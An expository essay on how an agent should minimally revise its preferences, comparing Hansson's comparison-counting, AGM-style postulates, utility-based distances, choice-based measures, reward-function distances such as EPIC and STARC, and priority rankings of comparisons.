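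Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, sets out how revision works. A preference relation is a set of ordered pairs, and the pair (A, B) records that the agent ranks A above B. An agent who accepts a new comparison moves to the most similar relation that contains it and still meets conditions such as transitivity. To compare two relations, Hansson collects the pairs that are in one but not the other and gives this collection a score. Any scoring rule will do, as long as adding pairs to a collection raises its score. Grüne-Yanoff uses the simplest rule, which is to count the pairs. (Hansson also lets an agent reserve some comparisons to change last.)

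In Grüne-Yanoff's example, a diner prefers an Afghan restaurant (A) to a Bangladeshi one (B), and the Bangladeshi one to a Chinese one (C). After trying some of the food again, she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. She can't reverse that comparison and leave the rest alone, because C ≻ A, A ≻ B and B ≻ C form a cycle like the stamp collector's. If she ranks all three restaurants without ties, she has three ways to accept the new comparison:

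| New order | Comparisons she reverses | Number reversed |
|---|---|---|
| B ≻ C ≻ A | A ≻ B, A ≻ C | 2 |
| C ≻ A ≻ B | A ≻ C, B ≻ C | 2 |
| C ≻ B ≻ A | A ≻ B, A ≻ C, B ≻ C | 3 |

The last column gives the Kendall tau distance from the old order, which is the number of pairs of options that the two orders rank in opposite ways. For n options, it ranges from 0 when the orders are identical to n(n − 1)/2 when one is the reverse of the other. Grüne-Yanoff's own figures are 4, 4 and 6, because each reversal removes one pair from the relation and adds another, and both changes are counted.

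Minimal change therefore excludes the third order (CBA), but it doesn't determine whether the new order should be BCA or CAB. The diner can move A to the bottom or C to the top, and either move requires two reversals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes the same problem with three brands of mustard, and suggests that the input could also specify which option moves. If only C moves, the result is CAB, but that result depends on the extra instruction.

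Larger sets of options produce more ties. Suppose m options lie between A and C when the agent learns that C ≻ A. Each of them must change places with A or C, so the agent has to reverse at least m + 1 comparisons, including the one between A and C. She reverses exactly that many if she puts C directly above A, keeps the options in between in their old order, and inserts the pair anywhere among them, including at the top or bottom. That gives m + 1 nearest orders. Grüne-Yanoff mentions a lunch menu with 23 items. If someone ranks them all and then comes to prefer her last choice to her first, 22 orders tie.

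Even the case against CBA holds only if the diner has no reason to adopt it. Grüne-Yanoff supposes that the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef. Coming to prefer Chinese food to Afghan might then be a good reason to prefer it to Bangladeshi food too, and CBA would be the most sensible revision. Grüne-Yanoff concedes that Hansson's model cannot easily express a rule such as "if you reverse A ≻ B, reverse B ≻ C as well".

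### Rott's observation for preferences

Rott's first observation was that when news contradicts a belief set, any two revisions each alter some sentence that the other leaves alone. This is not true of sets of bare comparisons. To reach BCA, the diner loses A ≻ B and A ≻ C and gains B ≻ A and C ≻ A. To reach CBA, she makes the same four changes and also loses B ≻ C and gains C ≻ B. The changes that lead to BCA are a proper subset of those that lead to CBA, so we can reject CBA without counting changes. Every scoring rule that Hansson allows rejects it for the same reason.

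Rott's proof needs sentences that combine the news with something else, such as "either the news is false or q", and a set of bare comparisons has none. But they reappear if we represent the diner by everything that follows logically from her preferences. Her old state then includes the disjunction

(A ≻ C) ∨ (C ≻ B)

because it includes A ≻ C. Under BCA both halves are false, so she loses the disjunction. Under CBA the second half is true, so she keeps it. She also keeps B ≻ C under BCA and loses it under CBA. Each revision now preserves something that the other gives up, just as Rott found for beliefs.

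Counting the sentences that change doesn't help either. Three options have six possible strict orders. If we treat equivalent sentences as one, there are 2⁶ = 64 sentences about the diner's ranking, one for each set of orders where a sentence could be true. Each order makes 32 of them true. When the diner moves from ABC to any other order, she loses 16 sentences and gains 16. By this count, BCA, CAB and CBA are equally far from ABC, as is every other order.

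The disjunction is a poor reason to rate CBA more highly. The diner accepted it only because she accepted A ≻ C, so once she gives that up, she has no reason to keep the disjunction. Schulte made the same argument for belief bases, and here the comparisons serve as the base. But people sometimes hold a complex preference directly. Someone may remember that she liked one of two soups better than the salad, but not which one, and a set of bare comparisons can't record that. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Hansson's later book, *The Structure of Values and Norms*, he represents a preference state there as a set of "possibly complex sentences about preferences". If we include such sentences in the state, Rott's observation will apply unless we measure change on the underlying pairs, as Hansson's similarity measure does.

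### Giving up a comparison

*Efficient Minimal Preference Change* (Alechina, Liu and Logan 2018) defines revision through contraction, as AGM does. Its agent holds a set of simple statements, each of which ranks one option above another, calls two options equally good, or calls them incomparable. The set is closed under a few rules, chiefly transitivity. The language has no "and", "or" or "if", so the agent can draw conclusions like A ≻ C without acquiring any disjunctions.

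The rules never combine a judgement of equality with a strict preference, although doing so looks obvious. An agent might find ice cream and sorbet equally nice, and prefer fruit salad to ice cream because it is healthier, but have no idea how healthy sorbet is. Combining the two judgements would force this agent to prefer fruit salad to sorbet, which the rules are designed to avoid.

A minimal contraction keeps as many statements as it can without implying the one that the agent is giving up. Alechina and colleagues prove that minimal contractions are exactly the operations that satisfy six postulates. Five are close relatives of AGM's Closure, Inclusion, Vacuity, Success and Extensionality. The sixth, Minimality, takes the place of Recovery and fixes how many statements the agent loses. Suppose she has to give up B ≻ A. Let A< be the set of options better than A, and B> the set of options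 worse than B. The number she loses is

|A< ∩ B>| + 1

which is one more than the number of options between B and A.

For every option C between B and A, B ≻ C and C ≻ A together imply B ≻ A, so the agent must give up at least one of these two premises. The pairs of premises for different options have no comparisons in common, so she must give up at least one comparison for each option in between, as well as B ≻ A itself. She need not lose more. Suppose she gives up C ≻ A for every C in between. Transitivity could restore C ≻ A only through some D with C ≻ D and D ≻ A. But D would then also lie between B and A, so she has already given up D ≻ A.

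In the paper's example, Alice ranks apples above pears, pears above oranges and oranges above bananas. Then she hears that bananas are far healthier than apples and comes to prefer them. Two fruits lie between apples and bananas, so she has to lose three comparisons. One is her preference for apples over bananas. There are three ways to choose the other two, of which Alechina and colleagues describe the first two:

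- She gives up pears over bananas and oranges over bananas. Adding the new preference gives the order banana, apple, pear, orange.
- She gives up apples over pears and apples over oranges, which leads to pear, orange, banana, apple.
- She gives up apples over pears and oranges over bananas, which leads to pear, banana, apple, orange.

She can't do it by giving up her preferences for apples over oranges and pears over bananas, because transitivity would restore both unless she also gave up pears over oranges. She would then be giving up four comparisons instead of three.

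These three results are exactly the orders at the smallest Kendall tau distance from Alice's old one. When an agent with a complete strict order learns a single new comparison, minimizing the comparisons that contraction removes selects the same orders as minimizing those that revision reverses. Rott pointed out that the two criteria can select different results for belief sets.

Recovery fails for these contractions. If the diner gives up A ≻ C and A ≻ B, she keeps only B ≻ C, and regaining A ≻ C later does not bring back A ≻ B. An AGM agent would have kept the conditional "if A ≻ C, then A ≻ B", but this language can't express it. The failure matters little, since Recovery gave such an implausible result for the reader of the Cleopatra novel.

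Alechina and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a minimal contraction in time proportional to the number of options. It goes through the options in between and removes the preference for each over the lowest one, so it always picks the first of Alice's three possibilities. They remark that the choice doesn't matter for a single contraction, since the number of preferences lost is the same. But it matters to Alice, who will take a banana under the first order and a pear under the other two.

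The choice also affects later contractions. Suppose the diner, who ranks A ≻ B ≻ C, has to give up A ≻ C and afterwards A ≻ B. The algorithm first removes A ≻ C and B ≻ C, then A ≻ B, which leaves her with no preferences. Each step is as small as possible, but together they remove three comparisons when removing two would have been enough. She could have kept B ≻ C by giving up A ≻ B in the first step, but at that point she had no reason to.

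An agent who knows from the start which comparisons she has to give up can look for the smallest loss overall. Alechina and colleagues show that this problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. They prove it by translating a known hard problem about networks into this one. Given a network in which every two points are linked, the task is to cut as few links as possible so that certain pairs of points are no longer connected, even indirectly. If the points are options and each link is a judgement that two options are equally good, cutting links is the same as giving up judgements. So the problem is hard even for an agent with no strict preferences. It is easy in some special cases, for example when the strict preferences to give up form ranked chains with no options in common.

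Minimal change can remain an ideal even when the smallest revision is hard to find, and with only a few options an agent can try every possibility. But an agent with many preferences may have to settle for a revision that is only roughly minimal. An agent that learns things in sequence may miss the smallest total change even if it computes each step perfectly.

### Distances and the AGM postulates

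The methods described so far start from a measure of change. Haret and Wallner (2022), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, start from the AGM postulates and ask which methods satisfy them. In their example, a streaming service's estimate of a user's preferences ranks an arthouse movie (A) above a biopic (B) and the biopic above a comedy (C). The user then reports liking the comedy better than the arthouse movie.

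The old and new information are both preference statements, which are comparisons joined by "and". A statement can leave some options unranked, so several complete orders may satisfy it. Haret and Wallner represent the result of a revision as a set of statements, which together allow a set of complete orders. Their postulates restate AGM's for this setting. For example, every order the result allows must satisfy the new statement, and if the old and new statements are compatible, the result is both of them together.

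Their Theorem 1 is the counterpart for complete orders of Grove's theorem about possible worlds. A revision method satisfies the postulates if and only if it selects the highest-ranked orders that satisfy the new statement, using a ranking of all the complete orders in which those that satisfy the old statement share first place. The ranking is fixed for each old statement and may contain ties.

Kendall tau distance gives such a ranking. We rank each complete order by its distance from the nearest order that satisfies the old statement. For the streaming service, the result is BCA and CAB, the same as for the diner.

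But the postulates also allow much worse methods. Haret and Wallner consider a "drastic" distance, on which any two different orders are equally far apart. Minimising this distance amounts to amnesic revision. A diner who changed her mind about two dishes out of 23 would forget how she ranked the other 21. Her revision would still satisfy all the postulates, so the Kendall tau distance, rather than the postulates, excludes CBA.

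### Why the tie is hard to remove

Haret and Wallner would prefer the result to be a single preference statement. Their method takes single statements as input, so an agent left with a set of them can't easily revise again. But no single statement describes the set {BCA, CAB}. The two orders share only the comparison C ≻ A, which CBA also satisfies.

Theorem 2 extends this to any distance that meets four conditions:

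- The distance from one order to another is the same in both directions.
- Renaming the options in both orders makes no difference to the distance.
- If one order is closer than another to a given order by Kendall tau, then it is also closer by this distance.
- If two orders begin and end in the same way, the distance between them depends only on the stretch in the middle.

No such distance always returns a single statement. Suppose we rename A as C, B as A, and C as B. This turns ABC into CAB and BCA into ABC. The distance from ABC to BCA therefore equals the distance from CAB to ABC by the second condition, and the distance from ABC to CAB by the first. So BCA and CAB are equally far from ABC. By the third condition, both are closer to ABC than CBA is, since they each reverse two comparisons and CBA reverses three. The result is the pair of orders that no statement can describe. By the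 fourth condition, we can embed the same problem in a longer list.

The third of Haret and Wallner's assumptions, which they call mild, is stronger than it looks. Any distance that meets it must agree with Kendall tau except where Kendall tau has ties. Relaxing it doesn't help much. Suppose we require only that an order closer by Kendall tau is never further away by the new distance. Haret and Wallner report that, for three options, the drastic distance is then the only one that always returns a single statement, and they conjecture that this holds for any number of options. If so, an agent who always wants a single statement has to accept amnesia.

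Dropping the second condition, which treats all options alike, seems more promising. If the streaming service knew that the comparison between arthouse movies and biopics mattered twice as much to the user as the other comparisons, it could count a reversal of A ≻ B as two. The reversals needed to reach BCA would then total three and those for CAB two, so the two orders would no longer tie. The order A ≻ B ≻ C doesn't show which comparison matters more, so the service would have to get that information from somewhere else. Haret and Wallner solve this by giving the agent a ranking of its comparisons.

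### Acting on a tie

Without such a ranking, the diner has two equally close orders and still has to choose a restaurant. If only the Afghan and Chinese restaurants are open, both orders favour the Chinese one. If all three are open, she can rule out the Afghan one, but BCA ranks the Bangladeshi first and CAB the Chinese. The orders also disagree if the Bangladeshi restaurant and only one other are open. Before she changed her mind, she could have chosen in all of these cases.

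If she picks one of the two orders afresh each time she has to choose, she could pay ten cents to swap a Bangladeshi meal for a Chinese one while following CAB, and another ten cents to swap it back while following BCA. She avoids this if she picks one order and sticks to it, like an agent who follows the algorithm of Alechina and colleagues. Her choices are then consistent, but nothing in her old preferences explains why she keeps A ≻ B and not B ≻ C.

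Alternatively, the diner can keep only what the two orders have in common, which is C ≻ A, and have no view about where B belongs. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021), which presents an earlier version of their theory, has the agent give up both comparisons in this way when it is indifferent between them. This policy is more cautious, but it readmits CBA, the one order that minimal change had excluded. With three options it gives the same result as amnesia, but with more options it does better. If the diner also has a fourth restaurant, D, at the bottom of her list, she still ranks A, B and C above D, whereas an amnesic diner forgets those comparisons too.

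Mindolin and Chomicki (2010), in *Contracting preference relations for database applications*, offer two policies for contraction, minimal and meet. A contraction is minimal if no other successful contraction removes only part of what it removes, so two minimal contractions can differ in size. Minimal contraction suits a user who doesn't care which minimal contraction is used. A meet contraction removes every preference that at least one minimal contraction would remove. It suits a user who doesn't know, or won't reveal, which minimal contraction she would choose.

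In a case adapted from Mindolin and Chomicki, Mary ranks five cars from first to fifth. The second is out of stock, and the dealer notices that she is equally interested in the first, third and fifth. Her preferences for the first car over the third, and for the first, third and fourth over the fifth, therefore have to go. To keep the rest transitive, she must also give up either her preference for the first car over the second, or her preferences for the second over both the third and the fifth. Both contractions are minimal in Mindolin and Chomicki's sense, but the first option removes one comparison fewer, so a rule that counts removed comparisons would select it. A meet contraction removes all three of these further comparisons, so Mary's only remaining preferences are for each of the first three cars over the fourth.

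Some ties disappear if we count only the comparisons an agent has actually made. Grüne-Yanoff describes two agents who both prefer A to B and B to C. The first has never compared A with C, while the second prefers A to C. Both then come to prefer C to B, and later B to A. Before the last change, the first agent holds only A ≻ B and C ≻ B, so she only has to reverse A ≻ B. The second ranks A ≻ C ≻ B, so she must also reverse either A ≻ C or C ≻ B, and these options tie. Grüne-Yanoff thinks the first agent has no reason to reverse C ≻ B, since that would only save a preference for A over C that she never had.

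This works only if the model forbids cycles without requiring transitivity, because transitivity would have committed the first agent to A ≻ C from the start. The approach also doesn't help the original diner. Even if she had compared only A with B and B with C, accepting C ≻ A would force her to give up one of those comparisons, and giving up either counts as one change.

The dynamic-logic approach that Johan van Benthem and Fenrong Liu developed in 2007 also avoids ties, because it doesn't search for the nearest order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one of its operations, radical upgrade, which reorders preferences the way lexicographic revision reorders beliefs. If the input is the proposition that the diner eats Chinese food, that option moves to the top, the others keep their order, and ABC becomes CAB. Only one result is possible, but the input is stronger than before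 because it places Chinese food above both alternatives, whereas the diner had learned only that she prefers it to Afghan.

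## What makes one change to a value smaller than another?

The diner who came to prefer Chinese food to Afghan had two nearest orders, BCA and CAB, because each reverses two comparisons. Counting comparisons ignores how strong they are. The count is the same whether she loves Afghan food and barely distinguishes the other two, or likes Afghan and Bangladeshi almost equally and dislikes Chinese. A utility function records these differences, which can break the tie between BCA and CAB, but different measures break it in different ways.

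### Bradley's model of changing desires

The philosopher Richard Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, represents an agent by two functions, which he takes from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. One gives the probability p of each proposition. The other gives its desirability v, which measures how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true. If X and Y can't both be true, then

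v(X or Y) = [v(X)p(X) + v(Y)p(Y)] / p(X or Y)

The desirability of a proposition is therefore an average over the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each one is. If an Afghan dinner has desirability 3, a Bangladeshi one has 2, and they are equally likely, the proposition that dinner will be one or the other has desirability 2.5.

Now suppose the agent changes her probabilities or desirabilities for a partition, which is a list of propositions A₁, A₂, … of which exactly one is true. Bradley's rule for adjusting her attitude to every other proposition X is called generalised conditioning. With stars for the new functions, it says:

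p\*(X) = Σ p(X | Aᵢ) p\*(Aᵢ)

v\*(X) = Σ [v(X and Aᵢ) + v\*(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] p\*(Aᵢ | X)

The rule keeps conditional preferences fixed. Someone who prefers white wine to red, supposing dinner is fish, should still have that conditional preference after she learns that fish is unlikely. Bradley proves that if all an agent's preferences conditional on the Aᵢ stay fixed, then, given Jeffrey's axioms and a technical assumption, she must revise by generalised conditioning. He allows that these preferences may sometimes need to change, in which case the theorem only shows where the rule applies.

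*Preference revision and Bayesian updating* (2026) considers an agent who learns that some event has occurred and revises her preferences as little as possible. If she protects her conditional preferences, along with her preferences among acts whose outcome is the same whatever happens, her new preferences match those that Bayesian conditioning would produce. If she protects some of her unconditional preferences instead, the two may differ. A companion paper, *Bayesian update rules and minimal-change preference revision* (2026), finds that minimal change and Bayesian updating can also differ when an agent's beliefs are too vague for a single probability function. The standard rule updates every function the agent hasn't ruled out, which can remove preferences that a minimal change would have kept.

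Bradley's 2007 paper is mostly about preferences that change because beliefs do. Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, also uses generalised conditioning for changes in fundamental desires. If the agent's beliefs stay the same and only her tastes change, the second formula becomes

v\*(X) = v(X) + Σ [v\*(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] p(Aᵢ | X)

Suppose a diner who spends the evening in the old town is equally likely to have an Afghan or a Bangladeshi dinner. If the desirability of the Afghan dinner falls from 3 to 1, the desirability of the evening falls from 2.5 to 2.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.5.

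The formula works well for consequences of this sort, but as Grüne-Yanoff points out, it doesn't help the diner decide where to rank Bangladeshi food now. If X is the Bangladeshi dinner, then the probability of B given X is 1, the other two probabilities are 0, and the formula reduces to v\*(B) = v\*(B). The new desirabilities of all three restaurants are inputs to the rule, so she has to settle their order before she can use it. She also can't reject an order because the rule never leads to it, since for any two states of mind, there is some partition on which generalised conditioning takes an agent from one to the other.

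### Three measures and four options

Grüne-Yanoff proposes to fill the gap with a measure of similarity, and he compares three candidates:

- The number of comparisons the agent alters, as in Hansson's model.
- The number of options whose desirability she has to reassign.
- The total difference in desirability. For each option, she takes the gap between its old and new desirability, and then adds up the gaps. (Grüne-Yanoff first divides each function by its average, to allow for differences of scale.)

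He tries them on an agent who ranks A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D and comes to prefer C to A. For simplicity, he assumes that the options are equally likely and that their desirabilities are evenly spaced, both before and after the change. We can use 4, 3, 2 and 1. Of the 24 possible orders, 12 put C above A. The table shows those closest to the original order on at least one measure, and the complete reversal, which is furthest or joint furthest on every measure. The last column leaves out the division by the average because the average is the same for every order.

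| New order | Comparisons reversed | Options reassigned | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCAD | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| CABD | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| BCDA | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| CBAD | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| DCBA | 6 | 3 | 8 |

BCAD and CABD are among the closest on every measure. If we count reassignments, BCDA is also among the closest, because the agent can reach it by changing only A's desirability. This moves A further than necessary, past D as well as C, but the measure counts only how many items are reassigned, not how far they move.

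Total difference adds CBAD instead. The agent swaps A and C, which leaves B and D where they were but reverses all three comparisons among A, B and C. This result doesn't depend on the even spacing. A starts two points above C, so the two must move slightly more than two points in total to change places, wherever they pass each other. If they pass at the level of B, C ends up just above B and A just below it.

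### Testing the count of comparisons

Grüne-Yanoff thinks the count of comparisons is the most trustworthy measure. He finds it the most natural way to judge how similar two orders are. He also notes that the other two measures agree on which orders are closest only where the count agrees with them, so they seem to correct each other's mistakes. Finally, he argues that the burden of a revision depends on the number of judgements the agent has to change.

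The agreement disappears if we change the example slightly, so that the same agent comes to prefer D to A rather than C to A. Three orders, DABC, BDAC and BCDA, now reverse the minimum of three comparisons, and all three have a total difference of six. But the agent can reach DABC by moving only D and BCDA by moving only A, whereas BDAC requires moving two options. So the reassignment measure and total difference agree only on DABC and BCDA, while the count also includes BDAC. If agreement between the other measures is evidence of correctness, then in this case it is evidence against the count.

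The argument from effort depends on how the agent stores her preferences. A complete ranking of 23 lunch dishes contains 253 pairwise comparisons, but she could store it as 23 numbers. If her favourite dish becomes her least favourite, she reverses 22 comparisons but only has to overwrite one number. Grüne-Yanoff accepts that the reassignment measure is most plausible if options and their desirabilities are real items in the mind that the agent has to erase and rewrite. The argument therefore supports counting comparisons only for agents who store comparisons, and whether people do is a question for psychology.

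### Allowing for scale

Any numerical measure of change has to account for the arbitrary scale of utilities. Suppose an agent assigns utilities of 0.001 to A, 0 to B and −0.001 to C. If she changes these to −0.001, 0 and 0.001, the total difference is only 0.004, but she now makes the opposite choice from every menu. Multiplying the original utilities by a million gives 1,000, 0 and −1,000, a total difference of almost 2,000, yet she chooses exactly as before, even between gambles.

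Dividing a function by its average, as Grüne-Yanoff does, removes the effect of multiplying the function by a positive number, but not of adding a constant. The functions (3, 2, 1) and (13, 12, 11) represent the same preferences, but dividing each by its average gives (1.5, 1, 0.5) and roughly (1.08, 1, 0.92), which still differ. In his examples, he avoids the problem by first shifting the functions to a common average. The division also fails if the average is zero. This is awkward for a measure meant for Bradley's model, because Bradley favours giving the tautology a desirability of zero, which makes the average zero when the options are equally likely.

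A better method is to subtract each function's average from it, then divide the result by its length, the square root of the sum of its squares. Functions that represent the same preferences over gambles then become the same point on a sphere. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar picture to explain its own measures. We can define the distance between two values as half the straight-line distance between their points. This equals √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two functions. It is 0 for the same preferences, 1 for exactly opposite ones, and about 0.71 for uncorrelated functions. In the example with tiny utilities, the first change has a distance of 1 and the second a distance of 0.

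This measure can break the diner's tie. Suppose she originally gives the Afghan restaurant 10, the Bangladeshi restaurant 4 and the Chinese restaurant 0. The nearest function that doesn't rank the Afghan restaurant above the Chinese one brings both to 5 and leaves the Bangladeshi restaurant at 4. If she then puts the Chinese restaurant slightly ahead, she has the order CAB. If she had originally given the Bangladeshi restaurant 6, it would have stayed above the other two, giving BCA. If she had given it exactly 5, the two orders would tie again.

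Strictly speaking, there is no nearest function that puts Chinese food ahead, because she could always choose a smaller lead. A nearest function exists only if the input also specifies how much better the Chinese food is.

### Judging a change by the choices it leads to

An economist might object that preferences matter because they guide choices, so a measure of change should look at the choices directly. Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations*, show that the number of reversed comparisons is a poor measure of how much choices change. They take five ranked options and consider every menu of two or more. Swapping an agent's top two options reverses one comparison, and so does swapping her bottom two. But the first swap changes her choice from eight menus, while the second changes it from only one, because she picks one of the bottom two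 only when the menu offers nothing else.

They illustrate this with the 2020 US presidential election. Two voters who disagree about Trump and Biden but agree about the minor candidates will vote for different people, whereas two Trump supporters who disagree only about the minor candidates will vote the same way.

In another of Nishimura and Ok's examples, an agent with four options swaps the second and the fourth, which alters her choice from four of the eleven menus. A second agent loses all her comparisons, so any option on any menu is acceptable to her. Counting the pairs removed or added gives both changes a score of 6. Nishimura and Ok propose instead to count, for each menu, the options that are acceptable before the change or after it but not both, and add up the results. The swap then scores 8 and the loss of all comparisons scores 17, which reflects the size of the loss much better.

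For the agent who ranked A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D and came to prefer C to A, counting the menus from which her choice changes supports Grüne-Yanoff. There are eleven menus of two or more options. Moving to the ranking BCAD or CABD changes her choice from six of them, moving to BCDA changes it from seven, and moving to CBAD changes it from eight.

This measure still counts all altered choices equally, whether the agent gives up something she loved or something she barely preferred to its replacement. If a utility function represents the old value, one can also measure how much worse the new choices are by that function. Decision theorists call this loss "regret".

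### Distances between reward functions

Researchers in reinforcement learning have worked out such measures in detail because they need to check whether a machine has learned the goal they intended. They represent the goal by a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the machine takes. Reward functions can differ harmlessly in more ways than utility functions can. For example, one can add a bonus for entering certain states and a matching penalty for leaving them. With suitable discounting, the bonuses and penalties cancel along any path except for a term that depends on the starting state, so the ranking of policies (rules for choosing actions) stays the same.

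Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed an early distance of this kind, EPIC, in 2020. It removes these bonuses and penalties and then uses the correlation formula above. Skalse, Gleave and colleagues later found that EPIC can assign a positive distance to two reward functions that rank all policies identically in every environment. EPIC's limit on regret also grows with the size of the rewards, which can be enormous even when the best policy is hardly better than the worst. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adds that computing EPIC exactly requires access to every possible transition between states, so it is feasible only in small environments.

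As a replacement, Skalse and colleagues proposed a family of distances called STARC, which depend on how the environment works and ignore every difference that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The main theorems concern worst-case regret, which is the largest loss, by the standard of the old reward function, that can result from using the new one to choose between two policies. It is measured as a share of the gap between the old function's best and worst policies. A small STARC distance guarantees that this regret is small, and the reverse also holds. In an experiment on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

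This is not a complete answer for minimal change, though Skalse and colleagues describe it as essentially complete for measuring the distance between reward functions. They prove that all distances with these guarantees agree up to constant factors, which is enough to judge whether a learned goal is close to the intended one. But distances that agree up to a constant factor can still rank two revisions differently, and an agent looking for the smallest change needs to know which revision is smaller.

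Worst-case regret may be of little use to the diner in comparing the new orders. Afghan food was her favourite and Chinese food her least favourite. Whichever order she adopts, if only those two restaurants are open, she will get what had been the worst outcome instead of the best, so the worst-case loss is always the whole range. By this standard, even CBA is no larger a change than the others.

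Some later work has gone back to rankings. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced a score that compares how a person and a reward function rank possible courses of events, using a version of Kendall tau that allows for ties. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) favors this score over testing the policies that a reward function produces, partly because it covers the whole ranking and not just the top. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), by contrast, points out that differences among the outcomes with the highest rewards have more effect on what a system learns to do, and that comparing average rewards can miss them.

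### Verdicts, intensities and conduct

The diner faces the same disagreement on a smaller scale. The table below compares the three possible orders, given her original utilities of 10, 4 and 0. The second row gives the distance on the sphere to the nearest function with each order. The last row gives her total regret over the four menus that offer a choice, counting each menu once.

| Measure | BCA | CAB | CBA |
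|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons reversed | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Distance between utility functions | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Total regret | 22 | 24 | 30 |

All three measures rank CBA last, but the first ties the other two orders, the second ranks CAB first, and the third ranks BCA first.

Counting comparisons makes sense if her value consists of her verdicts, each of which she either keeps or gives up. Then it doesn't matter that she preferred Afghan to Bangladeshi food by six points and Bangladeshi to Chinese by only four.

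The distance between utility functions is appropriate if her value consists of how strongly she prefers one thing to another. CAB is the smallest change on this measure because her old liking for Bangladeshi food was slightly below the midpoint between the other two. Even so, its distance of 0.67 is close to the 0.71 between two uncorrelated functions. Reversing her strongest preference leaves her with intensities only weakly related to the old ones, although she has kept one of her three comparisons.

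Regret is the right measure if the point of her value was to get her good dinners. When all three restaurants are open, she goes to the Bangladeshi one under BCA and loses six points by her old standard, while under CAB she goes to the Chinese one and loses ten. This measure also depends on which menus she expects to face. If the Chinese restaurant is often closed, and she chooses between Afghan and Bangladeshi food twice as often as she faces any other menu, the total for BCA rises to 28 while CAB stays at 24, which makes CAB the smaller change.

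## Which preferences should give way first?

The diner can break the tie between BCA and CAB if she holds one of her old comparisons, A ≻ B or B ≻ C, more firmly than the other. For beliefs, entrenchment breaks such ties, and Gärdenfors could attribute it to the fact that some beliefs explain more than others. It is much less clear why a preference for Afghan over Bangladeshi food should outrank a preference for Bangladeshi over Chinese.

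### Ranked regulations

The problem of what to give up arose in law before it arose in the theory of belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, AGM grew partly out of Alchourrón and Makinson's joint work on legal codes, before they began working with Gärdenfors. A legislature can strike out a rule that is a separate item in the code, but some rules follow only from several items together. Suppose one regulation requires a licence for every motor vehicle, and another classes electric scooters as motor vehicles. To stop requiring licences for scooters, the legislature has to repeal one of the two, but the decision to stop doesn't determine which.

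Alchourrón and Makinson (1981), in *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic*, put the regulations in a partial order, so some outrank others and some pairs may be unranked. From this they derived an order over sets of regulations, which they used to rank the remainders, the largest parts of the code that don't imply the unwanted rule. If one remainder ranks highest, the repeal has a unique result. For example, if a statute contains the licence requirement and a ministry's order contains the classification, the repeal removes the ministry's order and keeps the statute. They also used such orderings to resolve contradictions within a code.

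The obvious source of this ranking is the authority that issued each regulation. Lawyers have long held that a higher law overrides a lower one. Moreso (2013), in *Consistencia mediante jerarquía*, argues that if the constitution is consistent, this maxim also excludes contradictions at every lower level, because two contradictory by-laws together entail everything, including something that conflicts with the constitution. But the maxim can't determine which of the two by-laws should go, because they have the same rank. Preferences are even harder to rank this way, since no authority issued them.

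### Priorities and second-order preferences

In Hansson's model of preference change, the experience that prompts the change determines which preferences give way first. Along with a new comparison, the agent receives a set of options that the experience has loosened. In Grüne-Yanoff's account of the model, she first looks for the orders that least change her preferences among options outside this set, and compares total changes only if several orders tie. If tasting good Chinese food loosens only C, then A ≻ B is protected and the diner moves to CAB. If a bad Afghan meal loosens only A, then B ≻ C is protected and she moves to BCA.

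This approach is sensible when the agent knows what changed her mind. But an ontology shift can redescribe every option. If that opens all her preferences to revision, there are none left to protect, and she must again compare revisions by counting changes.

In papers from the 1970s, Richard Jeffrey and Amartya Sen looked for a ranking in the agent's preferences over her own preferences. A smoker, for example, may prefer smoking to abstaining but wish he didn't have that preference. Sen's version ranks whole preference orders, so it could settle the diner's tie directly if she would rather have the order BCA than CAB.

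However, how firmly an agent holds a preference can differ from how much they want to have it. The smoker may lose his craving last even if it is the preference he would most like to lose. A second-order preference is therefore a better guide to what should give way, by the agent's own standards, than to what will. It may also need revising. A wish not to want cigarettes refers to the category of cigarettes, so an ontology shift that removes the category also affects the wish.

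### A ranking of comparisons

Haret and Wallner took up Sen's idea in their second model, but they rank single comparisons. The agent starts with a complete order, such as ABCD, and a strict ranking of its adjacent comparisons, which are the ones between neighbours: A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ D. Haret and Wallner treat these as basic because transitivity can't derive them from the others, so they probably came from explicit information. When the agent accepts a new comparison, she builds her new order in steps:

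1. She starts with the new comparison and every old comparison that doesn't form part of a cycle with it.
2. She takes the highest-ranked adjacent comparison and adds it, along with whatever follows by transitivity. If this would create a cycle, she leaves it out.
3. She does the same with the next one, until she reaches the end of the list.

Suppose she ranks the preference A ≻ B highest, then B ≻ C, then C ≻ D, and learns that C ≻ A. Her old comparisons A ≻ B, B ≻ C and A ≻ C are each part of a cycle with the new one. The three comparisons that put D last are not, so she keeps them. Next she adds A ≻ B, which together with C ≻ A gives her C ≻ B. Adding B ≻ C would now create a cycle, so she leaves it out, and the resulting order is CABD. If she had ranked B ≻ C above A ≻ B, the result would have been BCAD.

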